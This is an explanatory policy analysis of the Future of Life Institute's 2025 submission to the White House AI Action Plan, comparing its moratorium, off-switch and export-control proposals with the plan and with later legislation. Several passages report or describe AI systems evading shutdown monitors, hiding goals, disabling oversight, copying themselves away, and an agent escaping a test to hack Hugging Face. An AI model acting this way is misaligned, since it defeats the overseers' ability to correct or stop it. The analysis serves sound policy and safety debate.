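# The Future of Life Institute's 2025 submission to the White House AI Action Plan

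## The consultation, the submission and the plan that followed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. On 14 March 2025, in response to a public call for ideas, it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. FLI asked for eleven measures, including a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control. The White House published its plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan), on 23 July 2025. The administration wanted to speed up American AI development and remove regulation it saw as an obstacle. Its main concern was that the United States would lose its lead in AI, whereas FLI worried most that people would lose control of the technology.

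### The order and the request for information

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase that many respondents later quoted back to him. It made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". According to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to produce a plan. Trump had already rescinded President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which had required developers of the largest models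 to report to the government on their training and testing.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened the consultation with a request for information on 6 February. OSTP asked which policies would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, according to the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* from NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies. That wording favoured proposals for fewer requirements, but FLI mostly proposed new ones. Respondents could write about any AI topic, though OSTP specifically mentioned data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement, as JD Supra's *Trump Administration Seeks Public Comments for AI Action Plan* noted. The consultation closed on 15 March, and NITRD (2025) posted 10,068 responses on 24 April.

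### Five terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. A company can patch or withdraw a model if it has kept the weights private, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has released.

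*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary in their details. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), treats AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, according to FLI's *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, a newsletter from the same month. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks.

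*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, also replied to OSTP. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) described two ways people could lose control. AI systems are getting better at AI research, which could create a feedback loop in which each system speeds up the development of the next. They may also end up with goals that nobody intended, hide those goals, and resist attempts to remove them. METR called the second outcome plausible. Its requests were mild compared with these warnings, and included better security at the leading developers and formal standards for measuring what their models can do.

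### What FLI asked for

FLI was already well known in the field. In 2017 it convened a meeting at Asilomar, California, that produced an early set of principles for AI, and in 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, wrote the submission. He came from the Senate, where he had advised John Thune, now the Republican majority leader, for 20 years. He worked on the Armed Services Committee and on the Commerce Committee, where he led investigations of large technology companies.

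Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, arranged eleven recommendations under six headings:

1. Protect the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI or a rival authority.
   - Declare a moratorium on future AI systems that could escape human control.
   - Give the government understanding of, and visibility into, superintelligent AI.
   - Make an off-switch compulsory in all advanced AI systems.
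   - Enforce antitrust law against the concentration of AI in a few companies.
2. Foster human flourishing through AI free from ideological agendas.
   - Ban models capable of superhuman persuasion and manipulation.
   - Have OSTP and the president's AI adviser work closely with the White House Faith Office and religious communities.
3. Protect American workers from job loss and replacement.
   - Have the Secretary of Labor track AI's potential to replace workers, state by state.
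4. End the free giveaway of frontier AI to adversaries.
   - Put the most dangerous models under export control, open-weight ones included, with safeguards in the chips that run them.
5. Protect AI companies from foreign theft.
   - Make privileged access to the energy grid conditional on verifiable security.
6. Establish a whistleblower programme for the AI industry.
   - Work with Congress on a channel for reporting signs of control loss or negligence.
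   - Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, tell companies which security incidents they must always report.

### How FLI pitched it

The first section of the submission presents loss of control as a threat to the president's own power. Van Beek wrote that advanced AI could pose "existential challenges to the presidency" by letting autonomous systems or rival authorities undermine the executive. The antitrust request ends with a similar argument, that by enforcing competition law the administration can safeguard innovation, fair competition "and itself".

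Van Beek mentioned Elon Musk twice, first as the funder of FLI's earliest research grants and a continuing adviser, then among prominent people who had "called for caution" about systems beyond GPT-4. Musk was running the administration's cost-cutting drive at the time, so his name was worth mentioning. The word "caution" understated what the 2023 letter had demanded. Van Beek also cited the researcher Dan Hendrycks as an adviser to Musk's company xAI and to Scale AI, but left out that Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose concerns are much closer to FLI's.

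The appeals to ideological bias are more strained. Van Beek put the ban on superhuman persuasion under a heading about ideological agendas and tied it to the January order. He opened the case for the whistleblower programme with the danger of "engineered social agendas" in AI, although the programme would mainly serve employees who see a system slipping out of control or a company being careless. To support the Faith Office request, he cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a "magic intelligence in the sky", and argued that strategic discussions of AI largely leave out traditional religion, with which about three-quarters of Americans identify.

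FLI's staff talked differently to other audiences. In April its policy director told a gathering of AI researchers what a serious plan should contain. *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025) listed the moratorium, a shutdown mechanism, measures on chips and on manipulation, labour monitoring and incident reporting. It added compulsory testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Van Beek had not requested, and did not mention the presidency, religion or ideological bias. Aguirre's essay of the same spring, *Keep the Future Human*, urged the world to "close the gates" to AGI altogether. The submission never uses the word "extinction", so an official who read nothing else from FLI could have missed how far its worry extends.

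Still, many respondents tailored their arguments to the Trump administration. New America, a Washington think tank, argued that Biden's revoked order had served the same "human flourishing" that Trump's order promised. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, appealed to Trump as a dealmaker who could strike the biggest deal in history.

### The other submissions

The large developers mostly wanted policies that would make it easier to build AI. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, compared about a dozen submissions and found energy, infrastructure and faster government adoption of AI among the most common themes. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the government, and asked for a copyright regime that would let developers keep training on published work. Google opposed compulsory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets.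 Both companies wanted federal law to override state rules on AI. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of extra power for the industry by 2027, but it also wanted stronger chip controls, export restrictions on certain model weights and government testing of powerful models for national security risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, called for guardrails on the government's own use of AI. Contrary to FLI's fourth heading, it opposed limits on open models, arguing that they would not improve public safety and would let foreign rivals dominate the field.

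A smaller group wrote about human survival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the danger of superintelligence, told OSTP that AI poses existential risks to humanity. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* asked for more government capacity, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and argued that these steps made sense however likely one thought extinction was. Two months later, MIRI researchers wrote more bluntly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), judging that every path they had examined carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except one that leads to a halt in dangerous AI development.

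ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) put AGI perhaps two to four years away and compared building it to building the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. It proposed a regulator with three kinds of licence: one for training any model with more than 10^25 computing operations, one for data centres above 10^17 operations per second, and one for applications built on licensed models. The regulator would also forbid superintelligence outright and bar AI systems from improving other AI systems. By comparison, FLI's submission looks like a middle position. FLI shares ControlAI's fear and supports several of the same remedies, but its plan has no licensing agency for developers and is much less elaborate.

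The table lists FLI's requests alongside similar ones from ControlAI and the organisations in Just Security's comparison. Two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appear in it more than once.

| FLI's request | Who else asked for something close |
|---|---|
| Government insight into advanced AI | Anthropic, Google, CNAS, CSET, ControlAI |
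| Incident reporting | CNAS, CSET, Center for Data Innovation |
| Security against theft | Anthropic, CNAS |
| Protection from market concentration | CDT, CSET, News/Media Alliance |
| Tracking AI's economic effects | Anthropic |
| Whistleblower channel | CSET |
| Export control on some models | Anthropic |
| Ban on self-improving AI | ControlAI |
| Shutdown mechanisms | ControlAI |
| Ban on superhuman persuasion | None |
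| Role for the Faith Office | None |

Brakel went further, saying that almost all respondents favoured NIST as the body for oversight. He put the total number of respondents at 8,000 but didn't count those who favoured NIST, so this is best taken as an impression. Even so, the overlap makes it hard to credit FLI with anything in the Action Plan. If the White House adopted incident reporting or model testing, it could have taken the idea from several organisations, most of them with more money or better access. Two days after the plan's release, the Institute for Security and Technology, another respondent, wrote that it was also pleased to find many of its issues in the administration's new AI orders (IST, 2025). Decent evidence of FLI's influence would have to come from the proposals in the lower rows of the table, which few or no others made.

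### The Action Plan's case

The 23-page Action Plan carries the names of Michael Kratsios, director of OSTP, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, counted over 90 federal actions in it. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that agencies could take these steps over one to three years with the money and legal powers they already had. Limiting the plan to such steps by itself worked against some of FLI's proposals. Van Beek himself expected the whistleblower programme and penalties on manipulative AI to need action by Congress.

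The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so America must win the AI race as it won the race to the moon. It describes the prize as "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once. Under the plan, private companies are to win the race, while the government provides them with electricity, chips, data and foreign customers and otherwise interferes little.

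The plan therefore treats regulation mainly as a hazard. It quotes Vice President Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules would favour incumbents and paralyse an unusually promising technology. Van Beek also feared the incumbents, but wanted antitrust enforcers to deal with them. The White House argued that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Under the plan, agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funds. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), read the funding condition as a second attempt at a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress had just rejected. In December 2025 Trump again treated regulation as a hazard in another order, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),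 in which he accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry".

The plan groups its measures into three pillars. The first, on innovation, is the longest and includes deregulation, open-weight models, worker training, military adoption and research on how AI systems work. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits for data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, would have the government sell American AI to allies, tighten chip controls against adversaries and test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to infrastructure and federal adoption, in a statement that the White House reprinted in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

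The race argument rests on the undefended assumption that the country that builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. ControlAI denied this, warning that superintelligence would endanger the United States no matter who built it. In that case, the United States would not benefit from building it first. But if ControlAI is wrong, or such systems are a long way off, a pause by America alone could hand the lead to China. Much of the disagreement between FLI and the White House is about whether the country that builds such a system could control it. The Action Plan does not address this question, and the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in its text.

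The White House did see dangers, though. One principle it applied across all three pillars was to prevent the misuse and theft of AI and watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", which it said would take "constant vigilance". It named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as near-term concerns, and told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, to evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers. It also conceded that the inner workings of these models "are poorly understood". FLI shares that view, but the White House drew a narrower conclusion from it, that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and it prescribed research.

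## Halting and switching off advanced AI systems

Two of FLI's requests would restrain AI systems directly, but the Action Plan contains neither. The moratorium would stop companies from building certain systems, and the off-switch would halt running systems that misbehave.

### The moratorium

Van Beek asked the government to pause the development of "future AI systems with the potential to escape human control", including systems capable of self-improvement and self-replication (copying themselves onto other computers). This wording would still allow AGI that stayed under human control, but it might prohibit a much less capable program that spread itself from server to server.

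FLI's best argument is that a loss of control may be impossible to undo. Companies usually repair faulty products after release, but they can't repair a system they no longer control, so the safeguards have to exist before the system does. Self-improvement makes this harder because a system that changes itself may stop behaving as its developers' tests predicted. Van Beek wanted the pause to give people time to develop safeguards and rules. He also argued that the danger was not far-fetched because companies were openly pursuing such systems, and he cited Reflection AI, a start-up whose website gave its goal as building "superintelligent autonomous systems". If the harm is permanent, even a modest chance of it could justify a delay.

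The proposal, though, lacks much of the detail a law would need. Van Beek did not say how to measure a system's potential to escape, which agency would enforce the moratorium or when it would end. Measurement is the hardest of these because developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it after training, when the forbidden system would already exist. ControlAI avoided this problem by setting its limits in computing operations, but such limits restrict harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. Van Beek's wording also shifts from systems with the "potential" to escape, which might cover every frontier model, to "uncontrollable" ones, which might cover none until developers had already lost control of one.

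Seven months later, FLI specified when a ban could end. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement also targeted systems above a certain level of ability, rather than systems that might escape. It did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

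### The off-switch

Van Beek defined an off-switch as an automatic mechanism that "immediately halts" an AI system when it exhibits "dangerous or noncompliant behavior". Only a person could turn the system back on. Developers would have to test the mechanism regularly in various scenarios.

For the most capable and autonomous systems, the submission called for a dead-man's switch, under which a system runs only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Trains have long used the same principle to apply the brakes if the driver collapses and releases the pedal. Unlike an ordinary off-switch, a dead-man's switch halts the system even if a command to halt never arrives, though somebody still has to notice trouble to withhold the signal.

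The off-switch is easier to defend than the moratorium because it lets development continue and imposes a fairly small burden until it is needed. An automatic trigger makes sense for systems that can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alert. The rule about restarting keeps a system from reversing its own shutdown and gives the developer a reason to find out what went wrong. Van Beek also saw the switch as a defence against human opponents who might turn an AI system against the government.

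Van Beek's trigger is too vague to build, however. "Noncompliant" could describe a chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer as well as a system that copies itself to a foreign server. A sensitive trigger would produce false alarms, which become dangerous once hospitals or power companies depend on the system. A less sensitive one would miss real cases. He applied the duty to "all advanced AI systems" in one sentence and to developers of "large-scale AI models" in another, defined neither, and named no regulator. He also did not explain how the switch would work on open-weight models, whose users can delete any safety software that comes with them.

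Even a well-specified off switch may fail against a capable system if the switch is only software. Such a switch needs a monitor that watches the system, a rule for when to halt it, and a command that stops the computers. The system could behave well whenever the monitor is watching, exploit a programming flaw to block the command, or copy itself beforehand to a machine that the command does not reach. A system that plans well enough has a reason to avoid being turned off, even without a survival instinct, because it would do worse at almost any goal if somebody turned it off.

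Aguirre addressed the problem in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (April 2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had just found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including some that decades of human review had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos could also complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. A software off-switch runs on the same kinds of operating system. Aguirre concluded that people "cannot rely on software-based safety measures alone" and need to be able to stop AI in the hardware. He compared this to the security features that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, and said that AI chips already have similar features and that FLI had built a prototype.

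Hardware control would protect the off switch from most software attacks. Van Beek had already proposed something similar for the chips that run the most dangerous models, as part of his export controls. A chip can halt only what runs on it, however, and someone still has to decide when to use the switch. A prototype is also limited evidence of how well the method would work across millions of chips and against a system trying to get around it. Aguirre treated hardware control as a fallback, and repeated in the same statement that FLI believes nobody should build highly superhuman AI.

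FLI's two requests therefore work better together than apart, because with a moratorium in force, the off-switch would only have to stop systems too weak to defeat it.

### The Action Plan's research programme

The White House AI Action Plan proposed research into interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it produced a particular output. The plan does not define control, but the term usually means keeping a system within set limits even if it tries to break them. A robust system keeps working properly when someone deliberately feeds it misleading inputs.

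The White House's AI Action Plan called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, to lead a technology programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also promised to prioritise these areas in the next national research strategy, and asked several departments to organise a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. Its closest measure to an off-switch was on incident response, and would have agencies prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services, but none of these measures requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

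There is a good case for putting research before prohibition. A regulator can't ban systems that might escape human control without a way to recognise them, and interpretability research might provide one. It might also improve the off-switch, because a monitor that tracks a model's internal state should be harder to fool than one that tracks only its behaviour. Research is useful whether dangerous systems arrive in two years or in thirty. A mistaken moratorium would delay medicines and other benefits and, if the White House is right about the AI race, would also help China. The plan's research agenda also had wide support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, praised it and described many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus.

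This approach is weak because it does nothing to hold development back while the research goes on. If abilities grow faster than understanding, the results will arrive too late, and no company has to use them. Van Beek wanted a pause to make time for safeguards, so he would not have accepted that research and a moratorium are alternatives. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the plan as calling for "major investment", but the White House named no sum. Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, written in the week of the release, warned that the research might end up as "little more than lip service".

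FLI had a mixed reaction to the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, told Transformer that parts of the plan were a "step in the right direction", but he called it "at best a start" and a "missed opportunity" to talk about loss of control. Aguirre was more critical in The Verge's *Breaking down Trump's big gift to the AI industry*. FLI was glad that the White House had acknowledged the risks of bioweapons and cyberattacks, but Aguirre said that "Big Tech promises alone are simply not enough" and that the plan's continued reliance on voluntary commitments from companies left the country exposed to serious accidents and loss of control.

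### What a ban on self-improvement would now catch

By late 2026, AI was doing enough AI research to change what the moratorium would mean. METR, which had warned OSTP about this feedback loop in 2025, examined internal Anthropic data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It said it based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

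The definition of self-improvement determines how much of this Van Beek's moratorium would stop. If the term means a system that upgrades itself without human direction, METR's findings do not show that Anthropic has one. If it means AI doing the work that makes the next AI more capable, the moratorium would cover everyday research at Anthropic and very probably at its competitors. Officials would have to decide whether a model may write the code for a training run, whether it may also choose the experiments, and how closely a person must supervise it. They would also have to decide how to treat safety researchers who use AI in their work.

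These findings strengthen FLI's reasons for concern but weaken the case for its proposal as written. The feedback loop now appears to be operating, at least while people remain involved, and a ban that would have disrupted relatively little in March 2025 would now interrupt the leading developers' main business. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

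FLI has since used more flexible wording. According to FLI, Brakel called in September 2026 for pressure on companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". A limit is easier to reconcile with current practice than a moratorium, but it is even more important to define it with a number or a rule.

### From Trump's remark to a bill

The proposal for an off-switch has made more progress in Washington than the proposed moratorium. In an interview that Fox Business aired on 15 April 2026, Trump said "there should be" when asked whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch. Aguirre said the president was "exactly right". The Future of Life Institute later described the remark more cautiously as "some measure of support", which is a fairer description of such a brief answer.

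Trump did not follow it with a requirement. His next executive order on AI relied on voluntary cooperation from developers and focused on cybersecurity and national security, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Aguirre welcomed the order as an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

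The administration then took two commercial models offline without a kill-switch law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the department had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode showed that the government could get a model switched off when the company cooperated, but only by stretching export-control law beyond its intended purpose.

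Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. It would also give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order them to use that ability after a serious incident. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads FLI's work on AI and national security, supported the bill in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), noting that in controlled tests advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argued that companies that can stop their systems will be able to deploy them faster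 and in riskier markets, which is closer to the White House's own argument.

Van Beek wanted an automatic trigger, a dead-man's switch and regular tests of the shutdown mechanism. The bill requires none of these, although the department could add some of them when it writes the detailed rules. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objected that lawmakers' proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The bill answers the first question, but a real case shows that the other two are harder.

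### One incident under both schemes

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI had been measuring the agent's hacking skills and prompted it to attempt advanced attacks.

FLI's switch would have needed a careful trigger here, because the agent was supposed to hack and a monitor looking for hacking would have ended the test at once. A better rule would have been to halt the agent the first time it connected to anything outside the test environment. If that had worked, the agent would have stopped within seconds and stayed off until someone at OpenAI restarted it. But the agent had already got through one barrier and might have got through a software switch too. OpenAI would not have been fined if the switch had failed, because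 Van Beek's proposal didn't include a fine.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the incident. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only technology that a company makes available to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) pointed out that one of the models involved was unreleased. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. Lieu's office said that the bill addresses the problems this incident caused, but the bill's text makes that doubtful.

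If OpenAI had instead been selling the agent, and a customer's copy had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking it to, the bill would apply under two conditions. The computing power used to develop the system would have to cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and OpenAI and its affiliates would have to have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. If officials counted each model's revenue separately, a model released in 2026 would have no revenue from 2025 and would be exempt during its first months on the market. The department could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

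If OpenAI met both conditions, the attack would probably count as a loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The government would not have to show any particular amount of damage. OpenAI would have 15 days to report the incident, though Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the attack another way. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could order anything from suspending one customer's account to shutting down the whole system. OpenAI would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and warn its users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. A federal appeals court could then review the order.

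A company that failed to maintain a working shutdown capability would risk a fine of up to $2 million a day. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, so 25 days of defiance could cost $500 million, a full year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The largest developers earn far more than that from their models, so the same fine would be a smaller share of their revenue.

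FLI's switch would be much faster, which matters against an agent that can break into a company in minutes. The bill's advantage is that people would decide, and could choose a milder measure than a complete shutdown. It would also require the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules, a risk Van Beek did not discuss. The two schemes are compatible, since a company could fit an automatic switch for the first few seconds and still answer to the government afterwards.

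At the end of November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lieu would then be better placed to push it, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the chamber from January. The bill would still have to pass the Senate and, unless Congress overrode a veto, get the approval of the president, who has said only that there should be such a switch.

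## Keeping frontier models and chips from adversaries

A kill switch works only on a model its developer still controls. The fourth and fifth parts of FLI's submission deal with AI that reaches foreign governments or terrorists because a company released it freely or somebody stole it. The White House also worried about theft and American chips reaching China, but it wanted companies to release more models freely.

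### RESTRICT models

Van Beek proposed export controls on what he called RESTRICT models, short for "Regulated Export Systems with Top-tier Risk Implications for Critical Technology". Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends a technology to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for products with both civilian and military uses.

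NIST or a similar expert body would draw "red lines" to decide which models need a licence. It would consider whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks, for instance by finding unknown software flaws and automating attacks on power grids, banks or military command systems. It would also consider whether the model could help terrorists, above all by reducing the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. The body would take account of threat assessments from the intelligence agencies, which Van Beek hoped would keep the restrictions narrow.

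He did not say how dangerous a model would have to be on any of these counts. One sentence of the submission treats all frontier models as RESTRICT models, but a later one describes "a small category". The narrow reading makes more sense, since NIST would have nothing to decide if every frontier model qualified.

The export licence requirement would also cover open-weight models. American export rules generally exempt freely available material, so a developer could otherwise avoid the licence by publishing the weights. Van Beek doubted that terms of service would deter foreign agents, citing a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on Meta's Llama even though Meta forbids dangerous uses of its models.

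In January 2025, two months before FLI's submission, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also covered model weights. CNAS (2025) noted that the rule provoked a backlash from allies. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but exempted open-weight models. FLI would have removed that exemption and replaced the computing threshold with a judgement about how dangerous a model was. Van Beek didn't mention the rule, although it was the nearest precedent for his proposal.

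In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A year later, the administration's policy was not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

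### The dispute over open weights

The White House left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and wanted the government to encourage open releases. It proposed cheaper access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and a campaign to get small businesses to adopt open models.

Its reasons are good. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and a start-up can build on one without depending on a supplier. Researchers need access to the weights for many experiments, including interpretability work that might make AI safer. The White House also wanted the best open models to be American, because businesses and universities around the world may standardise on them. FLI has a further reason to hesitate, because it asked for antitrust enforcement to stop a few companies from dominating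 AI, and free models are one of the stronger checks on those companies.

FLI replies that it would restrict only a few models, and that releasing any of them is a mistake that cannot be undone. Most of the benefits would remain if NIST defined the restricted models narrowly, since a hospital summarising patient notes does not need a model that can attack a power grid.

It is harder to say how long the control would delay terrorists. If a Chinese developer released an equally dangerous model six months after an American one, the delay would be only six months. The White House expected the risks in American frontier models to be "a preview" of what adversaries would soon possess. A six-month delay could help against cyberattacks, because defenders could use the restricted model to find and fix software flaws first. It would help less against biological weapons, because there is no equivalent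 of a software patch for them.

For biology, the White House proposed screening DNA orders, a safeguard that does not depend on controlling models. Anyone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to turn the design into physical DNA, which laboratories often order from specialist companies. Those companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use only suppliers that do this, and would enforce this requirement rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. It would also have suppliers share data to spot suspicious customers.

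Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model gave the buyer advice, including a Chinese model that American export controls can't cover. But the rule would bind only institutions that take federal money, so a supplier could still sell unscreened DNA to everyone else. Screening and model controls would work well together, but the White House chose only screening.

### Chips that need permission to run

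Van Beek also wanted safeguards inside the chips that run RESTRICT models. BIS would license clusters of advanced chips above an unspecified computing threshold. Like a dead-man's switch, the chips would need regular signals from authorised servers to renew their licence. They would disable themselves if a check failed or if they detected that they were outside their approved area. Tamper-resistant modules would keep owners from removing the checks, and encrypted channels would let the chips report their location.

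For example, a hypothetical data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has 10,000 licensed chips and uses an authorised server in nearby Singapore. Each permission lasts 24 hours, and each chip requests a new one every hour. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key held in its security module, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server.

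If smugglers take 500 of the chips to Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, a reply takes at least 38 milliseconds, so the server does not renew their permissions. If they keep the chips offline instead, the permissions expire within a day. Either way, the chips are useless unless somebody breaks the security module.

The checks could also disable honest customers' chips. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a nearby chip may still reply slowly if the network is busy. The 10,000 chips make 240,000 checks a day, so if one check in 100,000 fails by mistake, the system will produce two or three false alarms daily. These do no harm if a chip can try again an hour later. But Van Beek wrote that chips should be disabled if checks fail, and did not mention a second attempt. In a large training run, thousands of chips wait for one another's results, so losing one can halt the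 whole run until it restarts from a saved copy.

An outage would be worse. If the Singapore server failed for 30 hours, all 10,000 chips would lose permission during the 24th hour and stay off for another six or seven. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the operator would lose about $200,000, and any hospital relying on the data centre would lose its AI service. Week-long permissions would outlast the outage, but they would let smugglers use stolen chips for up to a week. Backup servers would help, but they would give attackers more targets.

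An attacker who stole the server's signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and one who blocked the server could shut down legitimate data centres. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has urged policymakers to drop both tracking and disabling features, calling them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to 3DTested. The objection is much stronger against disabling than tracking, because a wrong location report does not by itself stop anyone's work.

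Chip licensing would also do more to hold back a foreign government's training runs than to stop a small group from using a leaked model. A chip normally cannot detect whether the model it is running is on a government list. Someone with a stolen or published model could run it on a cluster below the threshold, on older chips without the module, or on Chinese chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a terrorist group might need only a single server.

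### Location checks in Congress

The Action Plan was closer to FLI's position on chips than on models. It proposed to "explore" using location verification to ensure advanced chips are not in countries of concern, and to more closely monitor countries where smuggling is likely. It called for new export controls on components of chip-making machines, since existing controls mainly covered complete machines. It would press allies to match American controls, using tariffs if necessary, while selling them complete packages of American chips, models and software.

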